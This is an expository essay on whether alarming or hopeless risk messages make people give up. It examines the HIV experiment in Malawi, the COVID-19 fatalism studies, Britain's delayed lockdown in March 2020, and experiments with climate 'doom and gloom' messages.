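If each exposure to a virus carries the same independent chance x of infection, the chance of avoiding infection across n exposures is (1 − x)<sup>n</sup>, and the chance of infection is 1 − (1 − x)<sup>n</sup>. A person who cannot avoid four exposures may still be able to avoid a fifth. The fifth can cause infection only if the first four did not, which has a probability of (1 − x)<sup>4</sup>, so avoiding it lowers the chance of infection by x(1 − x)<sup>4</sup>.

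| Risk per exposure (x) | Chance of infection from the four unavoidable exposures | Reduction from avoiding a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34.4% | 6.6 points |
| 20% | 59.0% | 8.2 points |
| 50% | 93.8% | 3.1 points |
| 90% | 99.99% | 0.01 points |

If the risk per exposure is below 20 per cent, learning that it is higher than expected gives this person more reason to avoid the fifth exposure. Above 20 per cent, learning this gives them less reason, because the four unavoidable exposures will probably infect them anyway. At 90 per cent, avoiding the fifth exposure makes almost no difference to their chance of infection.

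Kerwin (2022), in *Scared Straight or Scared to Death?*, gives a formula for the turning point, based on work by Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. It comes at x = 1 − exp(−1/n), where n is the person's total number of exposures. That is 63 per cent for one exposure and 22 per cent for four. (The table turns at 20 per cent because it counts a whole fifth exposure, while the formula lets people vary their exposure by small amounts.)

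In Kerwin's model, people weigh the pleasure of sex against the chance of having HIV multiplied by how bad it would be to have it. A rise in the perceived risk of each act makes them more careful (economists call this risk compensation) until the risk reaches the turning point, after which further rises make them less careful. People can become less careful even if they believe their choices make some difference. At a risk of 50 per cent per act, avoiding the fifth exposure lowers the chance of infection by 3.1 percentage points, and someone who badly wants to stay healthy will still avoid it.

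The unavoidable exposures can be in the past or the future. A person who has had risky sex since their last negative test may infer that they already have HIV. Another may expect that a condom will break one day, or that they won't be able to refuse a partner. Kerwin extends the argument to people who know they have HIV and want to protect a partner. If they think the virus spreads very easily, they may conclude that the partner already has it.

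In this model, a deadlier virus always makes caution more worthwhile, because it makes infection worse without making it harder to avoid. A higher likelihood of infection, by contrast, can make caution less worthwhile.

### Kerwin's field experiment in Malawi

Malawi was a good place to test the model because many people there greatly overestimated how easily HIV spreads. As Kerwin explains in *People think it's easy to contract HIV. That's a good thing, right?*, the true risk from unprotected sex with an infected partner is about 0.1 per cent per act, or 10 per cent per year. Nearly half of the participants thought that a single such act was certain to transmit the virus. The textbooks for the relevant secondary school course mentioned the transmission rate only once, in a story about a young woman who caught HIV the first time she had sex.

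In 2012 Kerwin randomly chose 70 villages in Zomba district, in southern Malawi, where interviewers surveyed sexually active adults aged 18 to 49. In the 35 villages assigned to receive information, the interviewers ended the survey by explaining that the risk of contracting HIV from an infected sexual partner was about 10 per cent per year. One to four months later they re-interviewed 1,292 of the original 1,503 people, going through the previous seven days with each of them and recording every sex act.

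The information lowered people's estimates of the risk, so the predictions are the reverse of those for a frightening message. Risk compensation implies that people who learn that sex is safer than they thought will have more of it, while the fatalism model implies that those who had thought they were doomed will have less, because they now have something to protect.

The information cut the perceived risk of one unprotected act with an infected partner by nearly 40 percentage points, from an average of 74 per cent in the control group. On average, sexual activity rose by 11 per cent, or roughly one extra act every six weeks. But among the tenth of people with the highest initial risk beliefs, it fell by 49 per cent. These people also became about 25 percentage points more likely to say they had taken an HIV test since the first survey, which makes sense if they no longer assumed they knew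 the result.

The large fall is based on only 112 people. In the unadjusted figures, this group's average went from 1.7 acts a week to 0.9 in the treatment villages and from 1.9 to 2.6 in the control villages. Nearly half of the difference therefore comes from an increase among people who had received no information. Kerwin considers this increase consistent with fatalism, but it could also be chance. The drop in the treatment villages is statistically significant by itself (p = 0.016).

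The outcome was also self-reported to an interviewer. People who have just had a lesson about HIV may under-report risky sex, although it is hard to see why only the most frightened tenth would do so. Kerwin also could not randomly assign initial beliefs, and the people in the top tenth were older and had been sexually active for longer. The result held after adjustment for these and many other differences.

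Kerwin might have found the pattern by searching the data for it. The trial's entry in a public registry, *Testing for Fatalism in Responses to HIV Risk Information* (2020), was created eight years after the fieldwork, so it cannot show which analyses Kerwin had planned. However, a working paper Kerwin wrote before the experiment used the same main outcome and measure of risk beliefs.

The results fit the general idea better than the formula. Behaviour changed direction only among people who put the risk of infection from one sex act with a randomly chosen partner above about 80 per cent. Under the formula, most sexually active adults should have reached the turning point at a much lower perceived risk. The change was also abrupt, whereas the model predicts a gradual one. Kerwin suggests that people may use a rule of thumb that exposure is safe up to some amount and means certain infection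 beyond it.

As the model predicts, the fall was much larger among people who had been more sexually active before the experiment, but it was not clearly larger among those who thought they might already have HIV. Kerwin's measure of risk multiplied the perceived chance of transmission by the share of attractive local people thought to have the virus, and beliefs about that share accounted for the pattern. This fits poorly with a theory about how easily a virus spreads, although beliefs about transmission could hardly have explained differences between people when so many gave the same answer of 100 per cent.

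A second trial in Malawi also found that more hopeful information made people more careful, but apparently for another reason. A year after being given information about death rates in the population, participants were less likely to have risky sex, with an 8 per cent increase in abstinence (Ciancio, Delavande and colleagues, *Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviours*, 2024). The working paper on the same trial, *Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviors* (2020), reports that participants were aged 45 and over and also invested more in farming. A primary cause of the safer sexual behaviour was that participants now expected people with HIV to live longer, which made potential partners seem riskier. The result therefore isn't clear evidence that the information reduced fatalism, even though people in such places are often too pessimistic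 about their own survival.

Kerwin concludes that exaggerating a risk to make people safer can backfire, and the experiment supports this for people with extreme beliefs. Among the other nine-tenths of participants, believing the exaggerated risk seems to have slightly reduced sexual activity, so a campaign that corrected everyone's beliefs could increase risky sex overall. Whether it spread more HIV would depend on who the fatalists are, because a small number of high-risk people cause much of the spread. Kerwin thinks fatalists may be overrepresented among them, but the evidence is mixed.

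### An experiment in the first weeks of COVID-19

Kerwin found a reversal only at the extreme, but Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues (2020) reported one on average in *Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. They ran an online experiment with 3,610 people in the United States and Britain from 26 to 29 March 2020, as both countries were shutting down.

The team randomly told one group of participants that a person with COVID-19 would infect two others on average, and another group that the number was five. Both figures were honest, because expert estimates at the time ranged from one to six. The team assigned the figures at random because people who think a virus is very contagious differ in many other ways from people who don't, so comparing the precautions they already take would show little about the effect of that belief. Both groups received a figure because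 simply reading about infection might make people more inclined to promise to wash their hands. A control group received no figure, and the main analysis left it out.

This let the team use random assignment as an instrument, meaning something that shifts a belief but has no other connection to the behaviour. After the message, the high group's estimate of how many people a typical case would infect was about 5.1 higher than the low group's. People in the high group were also 2.55 percentage points less likely to say they would avoid people at high risk if the outbreak lasted two months. If the message affected intentions only by changing this belief, then believing that a typical case infects one more person reduced that likelihood by about 0.5 percentage points (2.55 divided by 5.1).

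Akesson and colleagues called this the fatalism effect. They asked about three precautions, each for the next seven days and for a week two months later:

| Precaution | When | Likely to take it (low group) | Difference in the high group | Effect per extra person infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid people at high risk | 7 days | 93.2% | −2.3 points | −0.45 points |
| Avoid people at high risk | 2 months | 93.7% | −2.6 points | −0.49 points |
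| Wash hands often | 7 days | 98.1% | −0.6 points | −0.11 points |
| Wash hands often | 2 months | 98.4% | −1.3 points | −0.26 points |
| Work from home | 7 days | 46.5% | −2.8 points | −0.53 points |
| Work from home | 2 months | 46.6% | −1.9 points | −0.37 points |

All six estimates are negative, but in the last column only the two-month results for handwashing and for avoiding people at high risk are significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and both only barely. None would remain significant after a standard (Bonferroni) correction for six tests.

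The team explained the effect with a model of the choice between staying at home and going out. A person who stays at home still has a chance p of catching the virus, perhaps while shopping for food. Going out adds a further risk q, which matters only if the person would otherwise have avoided infection. Staying at home therefore lowers the chance of infection by q(1 − p). If news about how contagious the virus is changes p and q equally, it can reduce precautions only when people think they have at least a 75 per cent chance of catching the virus if they socialise.

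### How much to trust the COVID-19 result

Akesson and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only what people said they would do. At the time of the survey, almost everyone said they would take the two precautions that gave significant results. Willingness to wash hands fell by 1.3 percentage points from 98.4 per cent, or about one person in 75. From small differences like this, the team calculated that raising the average belief by eight would cost at least $3.7 billion in American deaths through reduced handwashing alone. This estimate assumes that a changed survey answer means a change in behaviour that lasts for months.

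Participants' beliefs are hard to interpret. On average, they thought that one person with COVID-19 would infect 28 others, far above any expert estimate. Many gave 100, the highest answer the survey allowed. After reading that the figure was two, 61 per cent still gave a number above six. Some may have been counting everyone in a chain of infections that began with one case, which would change the meaning of "one extra person". However, the results hardly changed when the team dropped people who had answered 100 at the start or rushed through the survey.

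The message may also have worked through more than beliefs about contagiousness. Vilfort and Zhang (2023), in *Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments*, warn that dividing the difference in actions by the difference in beliefs does not give the effect of a belief if the information also changes actions through emotion. Participants saw a picture of the virus being passed on three times. The third round has 8 new cases if each case infects two others, and 125 if each infects five. The second picture could well have upset people in a way that a change of a few units in their estimate does not capture. People who had seen the higher figure were also significantly less optimistic about the future.

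Vilfort and Zhang show that even when the method is valid, it gives more weight to people whose beliefs respond most to the choice of figure. The estimate is weak evidence about people who ignored the message. They may include those with the most extreme and stubborn beliefs about the virus, who might be the most fatalistic.

As Kerwin points out, the results also don't vary in the way his model predicts. Under the model, people who thought the virus only mildly contagious should have become more careful on learning that it spread more easily, and only those with very high estimates should have given up. Akesson and colleagues divided people by whether their initial estimate was below 33, between 33 and 67, or above 67. The estimated effects were negative in every group, except for handwashing among people with the highest estimates, the group in which fatalism should be most common. The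 groups were too small for any of these results to be significant, so this is only weak evidence against the model.

Akesson and colleagues raise another possible explanation, which would fit a more uniform effect. People who think a virus is extremely contagious may assume that most of the population will catch it anyway, so their own efforts would do little to protect others. This is still a kind of fatalism, but about society's chances, and two of the precautions they studied partly or mainly protect other people.

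### Replications and contrary findings

Akesson and colleagues wrote that their finding needed replication. The economics index IDEAS lists dozens of later works that cite their paper, but none is titled as a replication. The closest experiment took place in the same week and tested a despair message more directly.

For *Fatalism in the Early Days of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Hayes and Clerk (2021) randomly assigned 851 Americans to read a fatalistic essay, an optimistic essay or nothing. Both essays opened with the same paragraph, which described the virus as an invisible killer that would probably kill many hundreds of thousands more people. In the fatalistic essay, the writer then called the virus unstoppable and preferred to let it run its course. In the optimistic essay, the writer argued that social distancing had worked in China and South Korea and would buy time for a vaccine. Participants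 then answered questions about fatalism, their support for distancing and lockdowns, and their own plans to keep apart from others.

| Compared with reading nothing | Fatalism about COVID-19 (*d*) | Support for distancing and other measures (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Fatalistic essay | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Optimistic essay | −0.22 | 0.21 |

The despair essay made people slightly more fatalistic but didn't change their support for measures against the virus. The optimistic essay increased that support. Both essays described the same threat, so the experiment comes close to testing efficacy alone, and its results match what Bigsby and Albarracín found for health messages. The sample was large enough to make a strong backfire unlikely, but the result is consistent with an effect of up to about 0.17 in either direction.

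Hayes and Clerk think the overall result combines two opposing effects. People who scored higher on fatalism were much less willing to support the measures (a correlation of −0.78), so the essay should have reduced support by making people more fatalistic. They suggest that other readers resisted the message and became more supportive. But none of the traits they measured predicted who would resist. The estimated loss of support through fatalism was also uncertain, with an interval from −0.27 to just above zero.

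The very high correlation may partly reflect similar questions on the two scales. The fatalism scale included the statement "Social distancing is NOT a good way to fight covid-19", and the support scale measured whether people planned to practise it. Someone sceptical about distancing would score high on fatalism and low on support without believing that the outcome was up to fate.

In the same study, more fatalistic people were slightly more depressed but slightly less afraid, after allowing for other negative emotions. Hayes and Clerk suggest that giving up can bring relief from a threat that otherwise requires constant vigilance. But neither essay changed depression or fear overall, and the optimistic essay made people feel somewhat more insecure.

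Correlational studies disagree. Jimenez, Restar and colleagues (2020), in *Fatalism in the context of COVID-19*, found that people who saw the virus as a death sentence were more reluctant to take the recommended precautions. In *Anticipating Greater Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Social Life* (2022), a survey of 188 Americans, those who expected worse health consequences were more likely to follow guidelines such as handwashing (a correlation of 0.34) and no less likely to plan social contact. People who expected the pandemic to do more damage to social life planned more social contact. Perhaps they had more to lose by staying apart, which would look like fatalism to researchers who measured only general pessimism.

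An experiment by Abel, Byker and Carpenter (2021), in *Socially optimal mistakes?*, suggests that people are more careful when they think the risk is greater. Participants overestimated their own risk of dying from COVID-19. Correcting their estimates did not affect their donations to the Centers for Disease Control, but it reduced the time they spent learning how to protect older people. Both outcomes are behaviour, not stated intentions. Adding accurate information about the higher risk to the elderly counteracted the drop in learning time.

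These findings do not refute the economists' model, because they concern how harmful the disease is, not how easily it spreads. Under the model, people should take more care to avoid a deadlier virus. *Anticipation of COVID-19 vaccines reduces willingness to socially distance* (Andersson et al., 2021) challenges the model more directly. In the model, a coming vaccine makes caution more worthwhile because it reduces the number of future exposures that a person can't avoid. Yet people became less willing to keep their distance, so good news can evidently lead to complacency even when it gives people more reason to stay cautious.

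People may also adjust their beliefs about whether precautions work to suit the level of danger. Angrisani, Samek and Serrano-Padial (2024), in *Competing Narratives in Action*, followed the same people through the pandemic and found that their belief in precautions tended to rise and fall with their perceived risk. If alarm usually caused fatalism, one would expect belief to fall as perceived risk rose. However, the participants may have been responding to conflicting information in the news as well as to their own fears.

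Together, the pandemic studies offer modest evidence that some people become less careful when they think infection is very likely, but little evidence that this is the usual response.

### From one person's infection to a shared danger

The model applies only partly to catastrophes that people face together. In the example of the person with four unavoidable exposures, each exposure carried a risk of up to 90 per cent, and avoiding a fifth lowered the chance of infection by only 0.01 percentage points. But a measure that prevented all five would lower it from 99.999 per cent to zero. A collective remedy is therefore extremely valuable when the risk is this high, even though individual caution achieves almost nothing, provided that people can bring the remedy about.

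The model mostly leaves out collective efficacy, people's ability to reduce a risk by acting together, because it treats some exposures as unavoidable. In an extension, Akesson and colleagues let each person's risk depend on how many others keep their distance. Someone who expects everyone else to give up then has a reason to give up too. A despair message could therefore lead people to give up even if it contained no new information about the danger itself, but none of these experiments tested that.

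The model also assumes that the harm is all-or-nothing. A second infection with HIV adds little to the first, so further caution loses its value. Extinction through nuclear war would also be all-or-nothing, but other disasters vary in severity. A country that has already suffered one preventable outbreak still has good reason to prevent the next.

Kerwin's participants also had to give up something they enjoyed every time they were careful, so a small fall in the benefit of caution could change their decision. Rational fatalism should therefore affect career choices more than policy support, which people can express while giving up almost nothing. But people may join a field for reasons outside the model, such as the sense of moral duty that Tyler and McGraw found among antinuclear activists.

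A government differs from an individual because its decisions can reduce exposures that no individual can avoid. British officials were in this position in March 2020, when they doubted that the epidemic could be stopped.

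## Official doubt in Britain in March 2020 that the epidemic could be stopped

On 9 March 2020 Britain was still trying to contain the coronavirus by finding and isolating cases. HuffPost UK's *Coronavirus* reports that Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, warned that day against doing too much too soon, because people would "understandably get fatigued". Three days later the government gave up on containment.

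### The statements of 12 and 13 March

Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced the change on 12 March at a press conference with Whitty and Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser. The official text, *Prime Minister's statement on coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020), contains the line people remembered: "many more families are going to lose loved ones before their time." Johnson also promised that the country would get through the epidemic.

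A fuller transcript, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *UK Prime Minister Boris Johnson holds a press conference on coronavirus* (2025), includes the advisers' remarks. Vallance said the aim was to delay and lower the peak of infections so that hospitals could cope. "It's not possible to stop everybody getting it," he said, and he added that it was also not desirable because the population needed some immunity. Whitty gave a worst case in which 80 per cent of people caught the virus, and put the death rate among those infected at 1 per cent or less. He declined to multiply the two figures because he considered the 80 per cent speculative. For a population of about 67 million, multiplying them gives up to about 540,000 deaths.

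All three men doubted stricter measures, for different reasons. Vallance said that closing schools would help only slightly and would have to last 13 to 16 weeks. He put the chance of keeping children apart for that long at zero. Whitty said behavioural science showed that enthusiasm flags, so the government should act at "the last point it is reasonable". Johnson acknowledged that some countries had greatly reduced infections, but feared that the disease would surge back a few months after drastic restrictions.

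The next morning Vallance defended the policy in a BBC radio interview, which the Spectator published as *How ‘herd immunity’ can help fight coronavirus*. "You can't stop it," he said of the epidemic. He expected a virus to bounce back at the wrong time if a country suppressed it very hard, so the aim was "not to suppress it completely". He also said the government should change its mind if the evidence changed. After reports that ministers wanted as many as 60 per cent of Britons to catch the virus, the health secretary, Matt Hancock, denied that herd immunity was part of the plan, according to PoliticsHome's *Matt Hancock insists 'herd immunity' not part of government's plan*.

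These were despair messages about the spread of the virus but alarm messages about the number of deaths. Vallance told the public that they could not prevent a large epidemic, but he also gave them something useful to do. He estimated that isolating people with symptoms and their households would cut the peak by about half, and that protecting older people would cut the death rate by 20 to 30 per cent. Officials ruled out suppression, a collective remedy that might have prevented most of the deaths.

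Some people inside government thought officials were ruling out stopping the epidemic too soon. The Behavioural Insights Team, which advises officials on how people behave, had been studying how South Korea and Singapore traced infections. In written evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), a witness from the team recalled questioning the "limited ambition" of the plan to delay the virus and being "quietly dismissed as not really understanding the science". The witness insisted that this was not just hindsight, though hindsight can distort people's memories of what they thought at the time.

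### The forecast in Report 9

On 16 March the Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team, which included the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, published *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, usually known as Report 9. It simulated the epidemic in Great Britain under different policies. Mitigation meant slowing the epidemic while letting it run its course, much as Vallance had described. Suppression meant reducing contact between people enough to make infections fall, then keeping them low.

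The table shows the results if each infected person initially infects 2.4 others. The suppression figures cover two years and assume that general distancing and any school closures begin when intensive-care units diagnose 300 new cases in a week.

| Policy | Deaths | Intensive-care beds needed at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 510,000 | 180,000 |
| Mitigation: isolating cases, quarantining their households and distancing for over-70s | About 260,000 | About 60,000 |
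| Suppression: isolating cases, quarantining their households and distancing for everyone | 94,000 | 9,900 |
| Suppression: isolating cases, distancing for everyone and closing schools and universities | 43,000 | 4,400 |
| Suppression: all of these measures | 34,000 | 4,000 |

The figure of 510,000 deaths made headlines, but it was close to the product Whitty had declined to calculate four days earlier. The more important result for policy was that even the best mitigation would prevent only about half of those deaths and leave hospitals overwhelmed. The team concluded that suppression was the only viable strategy.

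Report 9 was therefore a conditional warning. Its worst forecast applied only if nobody did anything, and it described measures that would prevent more than four-fifths of the deaths. It also avoided the ambiguity of a bare "99 per cent" forecast by estimating how many deaths each policy would prevent.

The simulations partly supported the officials' fear of a rebound. The simulated mitigation measures lasted only a few months, and Report 9 found that adding school closures to the best combination could lead to more deaths. If the measures began at 100 cumulative intensive-care cases, they cut deaths by 49 per cent with schools open but by only 29 per cent with schools closed. With schools closed, fewer people became immune while the measures were in force, so the virus had more people to infect afterwards.

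The Imperial team proposed returning to strict measures repeatedly until a vaccine arrived. In the suppression scenarios in the table, general distancing was in force for 72 to 81 per cent of the time. Whitty and Vallance had good reason to find this daunting, and the team warned that nobody knew whether a society could keep it up for so long.

In the model, however, waiting led to more deaths. For a slightly more contagious virus, with each case infecting 2.6 others, it projected 12,000 deaths if the full set of measures began at 60 intensive-care cases a week and 48,000 if officials waited until there were 400 a week.

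Because Britain acted, nobody can check the forecast of 510,000 deaths against the actual toll. The suppression forecasts are easier to compare with events, and they look optimistic. The BBC's *Lockdown could have been avoided* gives 227,000 deaths in the United Kingdom by 2023. That toll covers a longer period than the model did, and it reflects new variants and restrictions that governments often imposed late.

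### Why the policy changed

Johnson announced stricter measures on the day Report 9 appeared. In *PM statement on coronavirus* (2020), he attributed the need "to go further" to advice from SAGE, the committee of scientists that advises the government in emergencies. The new guidance, which the MP Richard Fuller (2020) listed for constituents, advised people to avoid unnecessary travel and non-essential contact, work from home where possible, and stay away from pubs and theatres. Anyone living with a person who had symptoms was to stay at home for 14 days. The guidance was voluntary at first, but on 20 March the government ordered pubs and theatres to close, and on 23 March it imposed a full lockdown.

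The government's language changed too. On 16 March Hancock told the House of Commons, "Our policy is to fight this virus." The next day Johnson also gave a conditional warning, saying that the disease would overwhelm any health system in the world "without drastic measures to check its progress". By 20 March he was repeating his ambition to "turn the tide" within three months. The danger sounded worse than it had on 12 March, but the government now said that people could beat the disease.

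The timing makes it less clear that Report 9 caused this reversal. Some of the Imperial team's analysis had reached Johnson's office before the press conference of 12 March, and the policy announced there was still mitigation. SAGE had considered an earlier Imperial paper, *Summary indicative effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 transmission* (2020), on 3 March. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 22 November 2023* (2023), Ferguson emailed another paper to Ben Warner, an adviser in Downing Street, on 10 March and was extremely keen for the prime minister to see it.

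New data arrived in between. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, it was clear by 13 March that there were several times more cases than officials had estimated, and that hospitals could be overwhelmed even if the spread was slowed. Report 9 explains that the Imperial team had reached its conclusion only in the previous few days, after experience in Italy and Britain roughly doubled the estimated need for intensive care. Other countries were also acting. Italy had already shut down, and Ireland closed its schools on 12 March.

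Most plausibly, the case numbers and hospital estimates discredited mitigation, and the modelling showed ministers what would happen if they continued it. The published report explained the change to everyone else. It may also have made the new policy harder to reverse, but there is no good way to separate the report's influence from that of the data it used.

### Behavioural fatigue and what people did

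"Behavioural fatigue" became the usual name for the idea that people would tire of restrictions if the government imposed them too early. Pagel recounts in *How the government failed on behavioural science during the pandemic* that hundreds of behavioural scientists signed an open letter questioning the evidence for it. Robert West, a member of SPI-B, the government's group of behavioural scientists advising SAGE, said that the term "certainly didn't come from SPI-B" and did not exist in the scientific literature, according to The Independent's *Government delayed lockdown over fears of ‘behavioural fatigue’*. The Behavioural Insights Team later said that decisions based on the idea were at odds with behavioural science.

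An outside scientist also said, like Whitty, that evidence showed people tiring of measures that began too early. The comment was collected by the Science Media Centre, which supplies journalists with experts' reactions. It is still unclear who in government was answerable for the idea. Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the Covid-19 Inquiry, used it as an example of advice that lacked accountability, and also blamed the overlap between several behavioural teams (Hallett 2025, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*).

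The public was more willing to comply than the advisers had feared. Google's movement data show that Britons were already moving about less before the lockdown became law. On 19 March Johnson thanked the country for its "huge efforts" to follow advice that was still voluntary. The Inquiry found that the "Stay At Home" campaign was effective at maximising compliance in the first lockdown. Most restrictions in England stayed in force until 4 July, almost 15 weeks after the lockdown began. Vallance had thought it impossible to keep children apart for 13 to 16 weeks, and the restrictions lasted about that long, although many children no doubt met during that time.

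People kept to restrictions for 15 weeks, which is strong evidence against the idea that the public could tolerate them only briefly. It is weaker evidence against Whitty's narrower claim about starting too early, because the lockdown began when hospitals were filling up and the danger was obvious. People might have been less patient in February. But by mid-March the practical choice was whether to start a week or so sooner, and the public could probably have tolerated the extra time.

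Compliance also depended on what the government did. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that confusion between advice and law undermined compliance, and that allegations of rule-breaking by ministers and advisers damaged public confidence. Officials could strengthen or weaken people's willingness to comply, whereas the idea of fatigue implies that it only declines over time.

### The estimated cost of the delay

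The Inquiry's report of November 2025 described the response of all four UK governments as "too little, too late". It concluded that the lockdown should have begun a week earlier, and cited modelling suggesting that this would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July 2020. According to the BBC, that would have cut deaths in the first wave by 48 per cent, from about 48,000 to 25,000. A week could make such a difference because each infected person was passing the virus to several others, so cases were multiplying.

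The Inquiry also said that the compulsory lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if voluntary restrictions had begun sooner, when there were fewer cases. That claim concerns an earlier decision and is separate from the figure of 23,000, which comes from a scenario in which lockdown began on or immediately after 16 March (Dunton, 2025, *Covid Inquiry*).

Critics objected to the number at once. The Spectator Australia's *Covid report* (2025) noted complaints that modelling does not establish anything. That goes too far, since any estimate of what would have happened otherwise needs a model. But the estimate depends on assumptions about behaviour. An earlier order would have saved fewer lives if people had already cut their contacts voluntarily in the week before the lockdown, or if they had ignored an order that came before many people had died.

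The estimate also stops in July, which is a more serious limitation. Officials had feared that suppression would only postpone deaths, and a count of first-wave deaths cannot show whether they were right. The BBC points out that the Inquiry did not claim an earlier lockdown would have reduced the total for the whole pandemic. The virus returned in the autumn, much as Vallance and Johnson had predicted. But the United Kingdom approved a vaccine that December, and people who had avoided infection until then could be vaccinated. Postponing infections was therefore more valuable than it had seemed in March, when nobody could be sure that a vaccine would work.

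According to the BBC, Dominic Cummings, who had been Johnson's chief adviser, accused the Inquiry of covering up the fact that experts had advised against serious restrictions. Pagel argues more cautiously that ministers were not simply ignoring their scientists, because SAGE did not recommend a lockdown until shortly before 23 March. Pagel thinks that the idea of fatigue probably delayed serious consideration of lockdown, but that we can't know whether a better understanding of behaviour would have changed its date.

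### Fatalism among decision-makers

The British case shows that well-informed officials can accept how grave a danger is and still dismiss a remedy that would greatly reduce it. British officials knew that distancing slows infection, and Vallance gave figures for the effect. Their main doubts were about efficacy. They questioned whether millions of people could act together to keep up distancing, and whether doing so would achieve anything lasting.

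One episode cannot show how common such misjudgments are. Historians and inquiries study disasters more closely than successes, and a government that rightly abandons a hopeless measure seldom faces an inquiry. This case also isn't evidence of how officials react to despair messages, because these officials were issuing the messages rather than receiving them.

The delay also has other possible explanations. The Inquiry found that Britain had too few tests to see how far the virus had spread, and that officials wrongly believed the country was well prepared. Officials may have waited in February and early March because they thought the danger was smaller or further off than it was, which is closer to complacency than to fatalism.

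The change of policy was also the opposite of the fatalism effect that Akesson and colleagues reported. As estimates of cases and the need for hospital beds rose, the government imposed more restrictions. The higher estimates made inaction look less prudent, because hospitals would run out of beds within weeks if ministers kept to the existing plan.

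## Experiments on frightening and fatalistic climate messages

British ministers adopted stronger measures when forecasts of the epidemic got worse. Climate researchers have tested whether the public responds to bad news in the same way. They typically give participants a bleak account of a warmer world, then ask which policies they support or offer them a chance to help the environment.

Most of these experiments vary how severe the forecast is or how strongly the message appeals to emotion, and very few vary whether the message says action can still help. The "doom and gloom" messages in experiments usually warn of disaster without calling it inevitable, whereas some public figures, such as the Canadian environmentalist David Suzuki, have said that it is too late.

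Climate messages of every kind tend to have small effects. Mario Herberz, Tobias Brosch and colleagues at the University of Geneva combined 71 publications with 216,033 participants and found a small positive effect on average, according to Muser Press' *Emotional climate messages motivate more action* (2026). Stories, and messages that inspired awe at nature, worked better than facts alone. Messages about responsibility, such as "success depends largely on you", evidently didn't convince people that they could change the outcome. These messages had little or no effect and may have provoked resistance.

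The average effect may be slightly too high, because studies that followed open-science standards found smaller effects. Most experiments showed people a message only once. Swissinfo's *Emotions beat facts at promoting climate action, says study* reports that the researchers expect repetition to increase the impact. That may be true of stories about nature, but Sandman and Valenti thought that frightening speeches further numbed people who were already numb.

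### How severe the forecast is

In *The limits of alarm*, Rodon, Guinjoan and Estruch-Garcia (2026) tested how the severity of projected warming affects support for climate policy in Spain. In April 2024 they showed 3,019 people a graph of global temperature up to 2100, ending at a randomly chosen rise of between about 1.5 and 4 °C. Participants also read that extreme weather would increase by 15 per cent in the mildest scenario and by 200 per cent in the worst. They then rated, from 0 to 10, how strongly they supported state funding for measures such as subsidies for electric cars and new renewable energy plants, and how willing they were to accept higher taxes to pay for them.

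The forecast made no significant difference to either answer, among people on the left or the right. People on the left supported the policies more than people on the right did.

The experiment could have missed a small effect. About 330 people rated any one policy after seeing any one scenario. If their answers had a standard deviation of about 3 points, a comparison of two groups would probably detect a difference of 0.65 points but would usually miss one of 0.2. Still, the result is evidence against a strong fatalism effect. If people gave up when the danger looked overwhelming, those who saw a rise of 4 °C should have been the least willing to pay, but willingness to pay was marginally higher at both ends of the range than in the middle. However, the tax question asked about paying to avoid the scenario in the graph, which implied that people could still avoid even 4 °C of warming.

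A year later the team ran a second experiment with 3,997 people. This time every text described a rise of 2.5 °C and mentioned torrential rain, floods, wildfires, heatwaves, droughts or no particular disaster. Mentioning most of these disasters made no significant difference either. Mentioning wildfires or droughts did, but the effects were inconsistent and ran in opposite directions, as one might expect from chance.

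Rodon and colleagues suggest that their forecasts were too abstract and that 2100 seemed too far away. Respondents may also have learned little from the forecasts, since only 2 per cent of them denied that the climate is changing.

### Doom and gloom in 63 countries

The largest test of an emotional message is a megastudy, an experiment that compares many interventions on the same outcomes. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 interventions or to a control group that read a literary passage. One intervention aimed to arouse negative emotions with a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change.

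Participants rated their belief in climate change and their support for nine policies, and said whether they would share a piece of climate information on social media. They could then do a tedious task, searching pages of numbers for certain combinations. For each page they completed, up to eight, the researchers paid to have a real tree planted.

| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Effect of the doom-and-gloom message |
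|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0 to 100) | Making climate change feel closer: +2.3 | None |
| Policy support (0 to 100) | Writing a letter to a member of a future generation: +2.6 | None on average |
| Willingness to share information | The doom-and-gloom message: +12.1% | +12.1% |
| Pages completed for trees (0 to 8) | None raised it | Fewer pages |

The increase in sharing was by far the largest effect in the study, with an interval from 9.8 to 14.6 per cent, and it extended to people who generally did not believe in climate change. The information they were willing to share told readers how much they could cut the emissions from their food by giving up meat and dairy for two meals out of three. People who had despaired would have had little reason to pass that on. But sharing takes almost no effort, and the researchers recorded only whether people said they would do it.

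The message appeared to reduce policy support among sceptics, whom Vlasceanu and colleagues defined as people whose initial belief in climate change was below 35 out of 100. Support also appeared to fall among people with a belief of up to about 65. The average was nearly 86, so most participants were outside this range. The team had not measured belief before people read the message, so it had to estimate initial belief with a statistical model. The loss of support among people with lower belief is therefore less certain than the average effects.

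The reduction in tree planting has attracted the most attention. Vlasceanu and colleagues plot it but do not give the number in the text. Their graph covers effects of up to one tree in either direction, so the message reduced the number of pages completed by less than about one, out of a possible eight. Participants completed 5.2 pages on average.

Members of the team treat this as a sign of despair in two popular articles. *Beyond the Doom and Gloom, Here’s How to Stimulate Climate Action*, in Scientific American, suggests that individual action might seem futile when the stakes are so large. The other, on the website Resilience, calls doom and gloom "the absolute worst for motivating action".

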